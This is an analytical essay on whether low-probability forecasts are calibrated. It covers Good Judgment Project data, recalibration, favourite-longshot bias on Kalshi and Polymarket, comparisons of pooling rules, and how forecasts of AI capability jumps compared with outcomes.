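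## Whether low-probability forecasts are calibrated

Lowering a pooled forecast helps if events that forecasters put at 1% to 5% happen less often than that, and hurts if they happen more often. Suppose a panel's forecasts pool to 3% on many questions. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 turns each 3% into 0.5%. The lower figure gets the better expected log score only if fewer than about 1.4% of the events happen. An organiser therefore needs to know how often events forecast at 3% have happened, and the main evidence comes from forecasting tournaments and betting prices.

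### Low forecasts in tournaments

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that won a four-year forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions.

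Friedman and colleagues tested whether small differences between forecasts carried information. They divided the probability scale into seven equal bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and scored the forecasts again. In the lowest band, from 0% to 14%, every forecast became about 7%.

| Effect of rounding the lowest band | Brier score, mean | Brier score, median | Log score, mean | Log score, median |
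|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 1.1% better | 7.5% better |
| Superforecasters | 86% worse | 32% worse | 70% worse | 55% worse |

Rounding made the superforecasters' low forecasts much less accurate, so the differences between those forecasts were informative. For the forecasters as a whole, rounding barely changed the Brier score and improved the log score. Changing a forecast from 0% to 7% improves its expected Brier score only if the event happens more than about 3.6% of the time, so the results suggest that many ordinary forecasters gave probabilities too close to zero. Of all the forecasts, 19% were exactly 0% or 100%, and Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1% and 99% to calculate log scores.

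This is indirect evidence about calibration, because the test measures accuracy instead of counting how often the events happened. The test also treats a 95% forecast that something will happen as a 5% forecast that it won't, so it groups forecasters who were too sure that something would change with those who were too sure that nothing would.

In the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman says that forecasters could reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance. The published results support this better for superforecasters than for everyone else, but even the average superforecaster could reliably divide the scale into only about 11 equal bands, each nine percentage points wide. About three-quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so only about a quarter could have been 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%.

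Individual forecasters can also be wrong in the opposite direction from their pool. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) explains that individuals are often overconfident, while the mean of many forecasts may understate what the group knows. For example, events that individuals put at 1% might happen 3% of the time, while events with a pooled forecast of 5% might happen only 2% of the time. An organiser who knew only that individuals were overconfident would raise the pooled forecast when it should be lowered.

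### Fitting a correction to past outcomes

Recalibration means adjusting forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier results. One common version is:

new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + τ

The slope γ is the same as an extremizing factor with a 50% starting point. The intercept τ moves every forecast up or down, including forecasts of 50%.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review evidence that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0% and 100%. Both habits would justify a slope above 1. But Han and Budescu also cite many studies in which people were overconfident, which would justify a slope below 1. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the best slope for pooled forecasts was usually above 1, but sometimes below it.

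A slope that fits the middle of the scale may fit the tail poorly. A slope of 1.2 lowers a 30% forecast only to 27%, but it cuts a 1% forecast to 0.4%. If most of the events in the data had forecasts between 20% and 80%, the organiser has very little evidence for the change to the 1% forecast.

An example from Han and Budescu shows how strongly a fitted slope can depend on luck when there is only one outcome. Two economists forecast euro-area inflation for 2001, and the outcome fell in a range to which one had given 30% and the other 70%. The best slope was 0.62 for the first and 3.91 for the second, a difference that mostly reflects who turned out to be right.

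Metaculus users have tended to overestimate the chance that the event in a question will happen. Correcting this requires a negative intercept more than a steeper slope. If the correction cut all odds by a quarter, a 2% forecast would fall to 1.5% and a 50% forecast to 43%, whereas extremizing from 50% would leave the 50% forecast unchanged. A commenter who analysed about 850 of the site's resolved questions in reply to Sevilla added that Metaculus forecasts had been underconfident before 2020 but had since improved. A slope fitted to the early questions would therefore have been too steep for the later ones.

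### How a market pools forecasts

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if the event happens. If it trades at 10 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is above 10% has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. The price then depends on how much each person is willing to stake.

Suppose each trader tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard model of cautious betting. If a trader has wealth w and gives the event probability p, and the contract costs m, the best number of contracts to buy is:

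x = w(p − m)/(m(1 − m))

A negative number means selling. Every contract bought must also be sold by someone, so the traders' numbers add up to zero, which gives:

m = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The market price is therefore an average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If each member of the sample panel had $1,000, the price would be 10.6 cents. The 60% forecaster would spend about $550 on contracts, while each 1% forecaster would risk about $905 to win $107.

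These traders' wealth also changes in line with the mixture argument. If the event happens, each trader's share of the panel's money becomes the weight an organiser would give them after applying Bayes' rule.

Real traders may not bet like this. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied Kalshi and found a median trade of only $35, which they consider very unlikely to fit the log-wealth model. Different betting habits would turn the sample panel into quite different prices:

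| How the ten traders bet | Price | Matching pooling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys or sells one contract | 2 cents | Median |
| Each has equal wealth and maximises its expected logarithm | 10.6 cents | Average of probabilities |
| Each spends the same budget on the side they prefer | 20 cents | Share of traders who think the contract is cheap |

In the last case, two traders buy at 20 cents and eight bet against them at 80 cents, so both sides hold the same number of contracts. Bürgi and colleagues credit Charles Manski with showing how little one can infer about the average belief from such a price. At a price of 10 cents, the traders' average probability could be anywhere between 1% and 19%.

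Weighting by money doesn't necessarily make the price more accurate either. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of large trades were less well calibrated than those of small trades because they were too close to 50%. The same pattern on Polymarket was not robust.

### Contracts that cost less than ten cents

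The favourite–longshot bias is a pattern in betting prices where unlikely outcomes cost more than their frequency justifies, so people who bet on longshots lose more, on average, than people who bet on favourites. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) traces the evidence back to a 1949 study by Griffith and cites Snowberg and Wolfers among the later researchers who documented it.

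Bürgi and colleagues found that low-priced contracts on Kalshi won less often than their prices implied. They collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025, and 106,209 of those prices were between 1 and 10 cents. Buyers at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees. The straight line they fitted to the data implies that contracts at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time and contracts at 10 cents about 8.6%. The line is only a rough guide at the lowest prices, since it gives a negative win rate at 1 cent.

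Some of this overpricing comes from Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent. A contract on an event with a 0.1% chance therefore costs at least ten times what it is worth. A buyer at the minimum price should expect to lose 90% of their stake, even if every trader knows the true probability.

Bürgi and colleagues saw some evidence that the bias had weakened in 2025, because the fitted line's slope was smaller than in 2024. But its intercept barely changed, and the line implies that contracts priced at 5 cents won about 3.3% of the time in 2025, compared with 3.4% in 2024. The improvement was therefore at higher prices, which matter least for forecasts of unlikely events.

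To reproduce the losses, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders' average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. They describe this bias as modest, but it would turn a true chance of 1% into an average belief of 5.4%. A model in which traders disagreed but had no such bias didn't fit the data. In that model, people who post offers and wait for someone to accept them profit most from cheap contracts, but on Kalshi even they lost money on them.

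The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had data on 588 million trades up to March 2026, and calculated the return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways:

| What counts equally | Average return | Win rate this would imply at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% | 4.0% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | 4.7% |
| Each event | +4.1% | 5.2% |

An event can have many contracts, such as one for each candidate in a presidential election. Events with many contracts tended to give longshot buyers worse returns, and they have less influence when each event counts only once. The 95% confidence interval for the return per dollar also includes zero, partly because winning longshots return so much. A contract bought at 8 cents returns 1,150% if it wins, so one win makes up for more than eleven losses.

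For a stand-alone question about a capability jump, the closest comparison is probably the average that counts each event once, and by that measure Polymarket's low-priced contracts were slightly underpriced. A question about which of twenty companies will release the best model is more like the elections that lower the other averages. An organiser who applied the Kalshi correction to both questions could easily make the capability-jump forecast worse.

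The bias also depends on the subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bets on longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency, whether they counted dollars or contracts, but made money in sports. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier studies that found a reverse bias in some betting on baseball and ice hockey. Bürgi and colleagues report that Berg and Rietz found no favourite–longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic exchange.

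Inexperienced gamblers don't seem to fully explain why longshots are overpriced. On Polymarket, longshot buyers lost money at every level of experience, and those who habitually bought longshots did about as badly as the rest. On Kalshi, betting against longshots may pay too little to justify the risk. People who posted offers for contracts costing 50 cents or more made 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%.

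### When the payout is years away

Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi prices only from the last ten days before a contract closed. Questions about AI often run for years, and during that time a price can stay well above zero even if nobody expects the event.

Suppose money earns 4% a year elsewhere and a contract pays out in one year. Someone who is certain that the event won't happen can buy the "no" side at 96 cents and collect $1, for a profit of about 4%. They could earn the same from a savings account, so they have no reason to push the price of "yes" below about 4 cents. The effect grows with the length of the contract:

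| Years until payout | Price of "yes" below which betting against it no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents |
| 2 | 7.5 cents |
| 5 | 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 32.4 cents |

A sceptic stops selling at these prices, though the market price could still be lower if nobody wants to buy. But a ten-year contract can trade at 30 cents even if every seller thinks the event is impossible. The effect disappears if the exchange pays the market rate of interest on stakes, so anyone who reads a long-dated price as a probability should first check what rate the exchange pays.

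Page and Clemen proposed this explanation for prices on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen found longshots overpriced and favourites underpriced when contracts had a long time left to run, but no significant bias close to the end. Le found a similar pattern in the newer markets. The average slope needed to recalibrate Kalshi's prices was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before.

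In at least one market, the main pricing error changes as the outcome approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that temperature longshots were overpriced mainly when the outcome was still distant. In the last twelve hours, the larger error was overpriced favourites. A single slope can't describe both errors well, and simple recalibration brought no statistically significant improvement.

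### How many forecasts it takes to find out

If forecasters give a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts could still be right, because there is a 4.9% chance of seeing no events when the true rate is exactly 1%. The usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 1%, but the result is also compatible with a rate of 0.1% or one in a million.

Telling a true rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about a thousand independent questions, with ten events expected at 1% and twenty at 2%. The Good Judgment Project's data had 380 questions, and only some of them were about unlikely events. Its 888,328 forecasts don't solve this problem, because thousands of forecasts on one question share the same outcome. Friedman and colleagues therefore used questions rather than forecasts as the unit in their statistical tests. Similarly, the 313,972 Kalshi prices came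 from 12,403 events.

Forecasters also have little reason to be careful with small probabilities when they are graded by Brier score. Reporting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Reporting 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.093 in the Good Judgment Project, so a tenfold error about a rare event would be too small to notice in their results. A forecaster with limited time would do better to work on questions near 50%.

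The log score penalty for the same tenfold error is about 0.014. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scoring for extreme risks partly because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score because the log score penalizes mistaken extreme forecasts so severely.

Scoring can't fix unstable judgements. Karger and colleagues point out that people give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise tend to ignore them. They suggest training people on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where the true chances are known. They also suggest breaking an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps, whose probabilities are large enough for forecasters to think about sensibly. For example, if a sudden advance requires three developments, and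 a forecaster gives each a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the advance is 0.8%.

Money gives market traders a stronger incentive to correct prices, but mainly those that are far too low. If a contract costs 1 cent and the true chance is 10%, a buyer's expected profit is nine times their stake. If the true chance is instead 0.1%, someone betting against the event has to put up 99 cents for an expected profit of 0.9 cents. Traders therefore have almost no reason to correct a price that is slightly too high, which may help explain why longshots so often cost too much.

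Forecasts of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, have a similar problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated about extreme outcomes. The paper recommends checking separately how often outcomes pass a high threshold and how far they exceed it. For AI, this would mean comparing the average forecast chance of a very high score with how often such scores occurred, and then checking whether the scores above the threshold were as large as forecasters expected. Both checks require more extreme outcomes than a record of rare jumps contains.

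### From elections and wars to AI

Some tournament evidence suggests that skill with probabilities carries over between subjects. Friedman and colleagues sorted their questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, and found that neither region nor topic predicted much about how finely people could distinguish probabilities. Their results were also similar for forecasts made long before a question closed and shortly before. A superforecaster who has learned not to give a coup a 0% chance may well avoid 0% forecasts on AI questions too.

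But even the longest forecasts in that comparison were short by the standards of AI questions. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't describe forecasts over several years. Questions about wars and elections also tend to have similar past events to count, which AI questions without a trend often lack.

Market prices carry over less well. Le estimated a separate slope for each subject on Kalshi, and for contracts more than a month from closing the differences are large:

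| Subject | Slope | What a 5-cent price would mean, using the slope alone |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.6% |
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.6% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 1.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 1.8% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 2.8% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 5.6% |

The last column leaves out the intercepts, so its figures can't be used as corrections. Le also left out prices below 5 cents, and estimates that about half of the variation in slopes between different kinds of trade is noise. Even so, a correction suited to politics would cut a 5% forecast to about 0.5%, while one suited to entertainment would raise it slightly. The table has no row for AI, and it isn't obvious which row AI should resemble.

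Polymarket's technology category accounts for only 1,016 of the 255,427 events in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data and about 1% of the money. The category's results depend on whether one counts dollars or contracts, so they don't show whether even technology longshots in general are overpriced.

An organiser could instead collect a record on AI questions alone, but their outcomes are unlikely to be independent. One new training method could bring forward results on many benchmarks at once, and forecasters who did not foresee it would make the same mistake on every question it affected. If a thousand AI questions fell into groups of twenty, with a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes in each group, they would provide about as much information as 95 independent questions. That is less than a tenth of the number needed to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

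## How the pooling rules have scored on resolved questions

No panel has forecast enough capability jumps for anyone to compare pooling rules on them directly. Existing comparisons mostly use questions about politics, current events and general knowledge. They show which rule did best on typical questions, so an organiser has to judge whether the result also holds for a lopsided panel.

### Tests on human forecasters

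Sevilla first recommended log-odds based mainly on a 2014 study by Ville Satopää, Jonathan Baron and others, who pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The average of log-odds had a better Brier score than both the average of probabilities and the median, and extremizing it improved the score further.

In 1978, David Seaver found little difference between the two averages when 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. Their forecasts stayed between 5% and 95%, a range in which the averages rarely differ much. Sevilla measured the difference by simulating 100,000 panels of ten. The two averages usually differed by less than 3 percentage points when most forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, but could differ by as much as 18 points when most lay between 0.7% and 99.2%.

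A commenter called Simon_M replied to Sevilla with a larger test, on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Half of them had at least 78 forecasters. Simon_M scored each rule twice, once with more weight on newer forecasts and once with equal weights (lower is better):

| Pooling rule | Brier, newer forecasts weighted more | Log, newer forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
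|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of probabilities never gives a higher forecast than the average of log-odds. On the sample panel, it gives 3.0% instead of 3.3%. Simon_M included it because a rule that lowers every forecast partly corrects Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate how likely events are.

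When forecasts are weighted by recency, the scores for the average of log-odds and the average of probabilities differ by 0.022. This means that the average of log-odds gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 69.1%, compared with 67.6% for the average of probabilities.

Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score but made the log score clearly worse. This factor turns a 10% forecast into 0.4%. If the event then happens, the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.99, while the log score rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

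### Better pooling or just bolder forecasts?

Mennen suspected that averaging log-odds had scored better only because it gives more extreme results, and that the average of probabilities would catch up if it were extremized too. Sevilla tested this on 899 Metaculus questions, using for each rule the extremizing factor that gave roughly the best log score.

| Pooling rule | Log score, not extremized | Log score with the best factor | Best factor |
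|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | 0.370 | 0.350 | 1.55 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.392 | 0.355 | 1.60 |

Mennen was mostly right. Extremizing both rules shrank the gap from 0.022 to 0.005, so more than three-quarters of the gap came from more extreme forecasts. The Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.111 and 0.112.

These two methods scored nearly the same on hundreds of ordinary questions, but their answers differ sixfold on the lopsided sample panel. The average of log-odds extremized by 1.55 is 0.5%, and the average of probabilities extremized by 1.60 is 3.2%.

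### Choosing the factor in hindsight

Sevilla doubted extremizing after a factor of 2.5 scored poorly. Neyman suggested a smaller factor, and when Sevilla tried 1.5 on recent Metaculus questions, it beat the other methods. Sevilla said this restored his faith in extremizing.

Simon_M thought this conclusion was wrong. Unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve them once the outcomes are known. By Metaculus's measure, its users' underconfidence had fallen from 22% before 2020 to 4% since, which left much less to correct. Simon_M also saw less reason to extremize when forecasters can see each other's forecasts.

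Sevilla replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly. He was about 70% confident that an extremizing factor fitted to the last 100 questions would beat no extremizing on the next 100. Simon_M tested that policy on past questions. It did marginally better, but over the latest 200 or so questions it was almost indistinguishable from the plain average of log-odds and from the median. Simon_M offered to bet against Sevilla at those odds.

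Sevilla later used Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which is about 1.73 for a large panel, instead of fitting one. It had a log score of 0.351 when starting from 50%, almost as good as the best factor in hindsight. It scored 0.340, the best result in the comparison, when starting from 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved "yes". But Sevilla acknowledged that using 36% was in a sense cheating, because he had calculated it from the same questions.

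The result for 36% is also hard to reconcile with Simon_M's. Moving forecasts away from 36% raises a pooled 50% to about 60%, yet Simon_M found that Metaculus users' forecasts were already too high. Until someone explains why both changes improved the scores, the 36% result is weak support for using a historical rate on other kinds of question.

### Pools of AI forecasters

AI systems can answer the same question many times, which makes it easier to compare pooling rules. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, pools ten separate runs for each question. The questions come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI and human forecasts of real events.

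| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.1140 |
| Average after dropping the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by 1.73 | 0.1085 |
| Average of probabilities, extremized by 1.73 | 0.1076 |

The three rules without extremizing scored almost the same, and extremizing improved the score more than pooling had. The developers set the extremizing factor in advance to avoid fitting it to the benchmark. When they learned a correction from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the preset factor. A correction fitted to one set of questions may therefore not suit another, even in the same field.

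The best factor in hindsight varies widely between data sets, and the differences have a huge effect on a low forecast:

| Forecasts | Best factor in hindsight | The sample panel's 3.3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical questions, 2014 study | 1.16 to 3.92 | 2.0% to 1 in 550,000 |
| Metaculus, 899 questions | 1.55 | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters on ForecastBench | 1.72 | 0.3% |
| AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench | 2.27 | 0.05% |

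Satopää and colleagues show that, in their model of forecasters with different information, a very small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm, but that doesn't justify a factor of 2.27. The largest improvements in *AIA Forecaster* came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024, so forecasts near 0% or 100% had almost no effect on which factor scored best.

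*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares rules for pooling the forecasts of two different AI forecasters. It sorts 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups with shared questions, and checks how often a pair of weaker forecasters does at least as well as the strongest one in its group. With equal weights, neither averaging probabilities nor averaging log-odds was clearly better. Averaging probabilities matched or beat the strongest forecaster for 6.2% of the 1,121 pairs, and averaging log-odds did so for 4.6%. But averaging log-odds came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score more often, for 33.5% of pairs compared with 30.8%.

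Learned weights produced a much bigger difference, with success rates of 28.1% for probabilities and 7.5% for log-odds. Some of this difference may have little to do with pooling, because the learned weights on probabilities don't have to add up to 1 and so can lower every forecast at once. The learned weights on log-odds can only move forecasts towards or away from 50%, or change how much each forecaster counts.

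Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that averaging probabilities clearly worked best. Fifteen language models answered without searching the web, and Douven scored them on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The average of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better, and the median had 0.343. The average of log-odds did worse than both.

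Answering 50% to all 94 questions would have scored 0.250, better than any of these rules. The models so often gave a high probability to the wrong outcome that the best simple rule was probably the one whose forecasts stayed closest to 50%. A logistic regression fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the pooled forecast. It scored better than the average of probabilities on only 46 of the 94 questions, but on some of those it was much better.

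Differences in confidence explain much of the conflict between these tests. Averaging log-odds did better on Metaculus, where the pooled forecasts had been too cautious, and averaging probabilities did better for Douven's overconfident models. An organiser who doesn't know whether their panel's forecasts are too cautious or overconfident can't choose a rule by counting how many tests each has won.

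### Who is in the pool

Simon_M concluded that weighting matters much more than the choice of rule. Giving newer forecasts more weight improved the log score of the average of log-odds by 0.039, nearly twice the gap between that rule and the average of probabilities. The worst weighted rule scored 0.392 and the best unweighted one 0.409 (lower is better). Old forecasts don't reflect what has happened since, and changing the pooling rule can't add that information.

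Metaculus also had its own forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result. It had the best log score in Simon_M's comparison, 0.359, though it was scored on only 722 of the questions. Simon_M noted that it had done less well recently.

Keeping only the best forecasters is less reliable than giving them more weight. A Metaculus employee ranked the site's forecasters by their earlier performance and compared the median of the top few with the median of everyone, over 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The top five did worse on average than all the others combined. The top 30 beat the others on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but they never clearly beat the full crowd. Removing the lowest-ranked forecasters made the crowd's median slightly worse, which may be partly because new users started with low scores and some of them may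 have been good.

Pooling only the best AI forecasters can give much better results than pooling all of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI bots and ten professional forecasters, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots lost. The top ten bots together scored −0.26, a difference that could easily be chance, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. That is about as bad as the top bots' score of −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, though the questions were different.

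Bots may differ more in quality than Metaculus users do, and many of them may make the same mistakes, which pooling can't cancel. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* also found little benefit from larger pools. With learned weights on probabilities, at least one pair of weaker models matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. Pools of three did so in 12, and pools of four or five in 11.

Adding forecasters to a panel can change its pooled forecast of a capability jump as much as changing the pooling rule can. If ten more people joined the sample panel and all said 1%, the average of probabilities would fall from 10.6% to 5.8%, and the average of log-odds from 3.3% to 1.8%. Whether this improves the forecast depends on whether the newcomers know anything the first ten don't.

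### Why the scores say little about unlikely events

Simon_M's script used a scale from 1% to 99%, so it treated any forecast below 1% as 1%. This protected the average of log-odds from its main weakness, which is that one extreme forecast can move it a long way. If the lowest forecaster on the sample panel said one in a million, the pooled forecast would be 1.4%. The script would count that forecaster's answer as 1%, and the pooled forecast would be 3.5%. The Metaculus results therefore can't show how the rule performs when one forecaster gives a recklessly low probability.

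An average score can also hide poor results on a few unusual questions. Suppose 20 of the 847 questions had the same forecasts as the sample panel. If none of the 20 events happened, those questions would improve the overall log score of averaging log-odds by 0.002 relative to averaging probabilities. If two of the events happened, the questions would worsen it by 0.001. The overall gap between the rules was 0.022, so averaging log-odds could still score better overall while doing worse on the questions that resemble a capability jump.

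Another commenter asked Simon_M to repeat the analysis for questions where forecasters disagreed widely, since the choice of rule matters most there. That would be a more relevant test, but it would still need enough unlikely events to happen.

### The break-even rate for the sample panel

Without such a test, an organiser can still work out how often jumps would have to happen for one rule to beat another. The rate of about 6% given earlier for the two averages comes from these log scores for the sample panel:

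| Pooling rule | Forecast | If the jump happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 10.55% | −ln(0.1055) = 2.249 | −ln(0.8945) = 0.111 |
| Average of log-odds | 3.32% | −ln(0.0332) = 3.406 | −ln(0.9668) = 0.034 |

Averaging probabilities is better by 1.157 if the jump happens and worse by 0.078 if it doesn't. Let q be the share of panels like this one for which the jump happens. The two rules have equal expected scores when:

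q × 1.157 = (1 − q) × 0.078

q = 0.078/(1.157 + 0.078) = 0.063

Averaging probabilities scores better only if jumps happen in more than about 6.3% of panels, or one in 16. Averaging log-odds gains a lead of about 1.17 over 15 panels without a jump, then loses that lead in a single panel with one. Under the Brier score, the break-even rate is 6.9%, halfway between the two forecasts.

The same calculation for the other rules divides the possible rates into four ranges:

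| Share of such panels followed by a jump | Rule with the best expected log score |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Average of log-odds, extremized from 50% by 1.5 |
| 1.2% to 2.6% | Median |
| 2.6% to 6.3% | Average of log-odds |
| Above 6.3% | Average of probabilities |

To estimate the rate, the organiser needs outside evidence, such as how often events happened after earlier panels had split in a similar way. These ranges don't determine the rate, and neither do the panel's own forecasts, because each pooling rule produces a different estimate from them.

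Collecting that evidence would take a long time. If the true rate were 10%, the average of probabilities would need roughly 260 independent panels like this one to lead by two standard errors. If the true rate were 3.3%, the average of log-odds would need about 145 panels to gain a similar lead, and a jump would follow only about five of them.

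## Forecasts of sudden AI advances against what happened

For most of the AI forecasts that have come due, progress was faster than the median forecaster expected. It is harder to tell whether forecasters habitually underestimate AI or were surprised several times by the same development.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some would be resolved within three years, while others concerned human extinction by 2100. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could earn rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters'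 skill would lead the two groups to agree. The groups still disagreed on most of the risks at the end.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
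|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were less wrong than their figures suggest. A score can land anywhere on a scale, so the figures are presumably the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many such questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50%. The experts' three figures average 30% and the superforecasters' average 12%, so the experts were somewhat too low and the superforecasters much too low. The olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, because AI either won gold by then or didn't, so its 2.3% and 8.6% are ordinary forecasts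 of an unlikely event that happened.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

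That may be one reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. An organiser comparing overall scores would have had no reason to prefer superforecasters or experts, although one group's average probability for the AI results was two and a half times the other's.

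Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public but worse than two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

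A no-change algorithm can't predict a capability jump. It would have given an olympiad gold almost no chance, yet it outscored most participants because predicting little change scored well on the other questions. A forecaster can therefore score well on average over 38 questions and still be badly wrong about the few that involve a sudden advance.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. They sorted participants by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero. This result supports neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't, but the test was weak. Luck strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions, which would hide a modest link, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little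 to do with skill at judging the danger from AI.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents ran on a model that the public couldn't use, and Quanta Magazine reports that their proof had passed a formal check in the programming language Lean. Several groups had forecast an event of this kind.

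The most pessimistic forecast came from AI researchers. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like these was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, had given a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

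| Forecasters | When | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, reported by Todd | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median year about 2054 |
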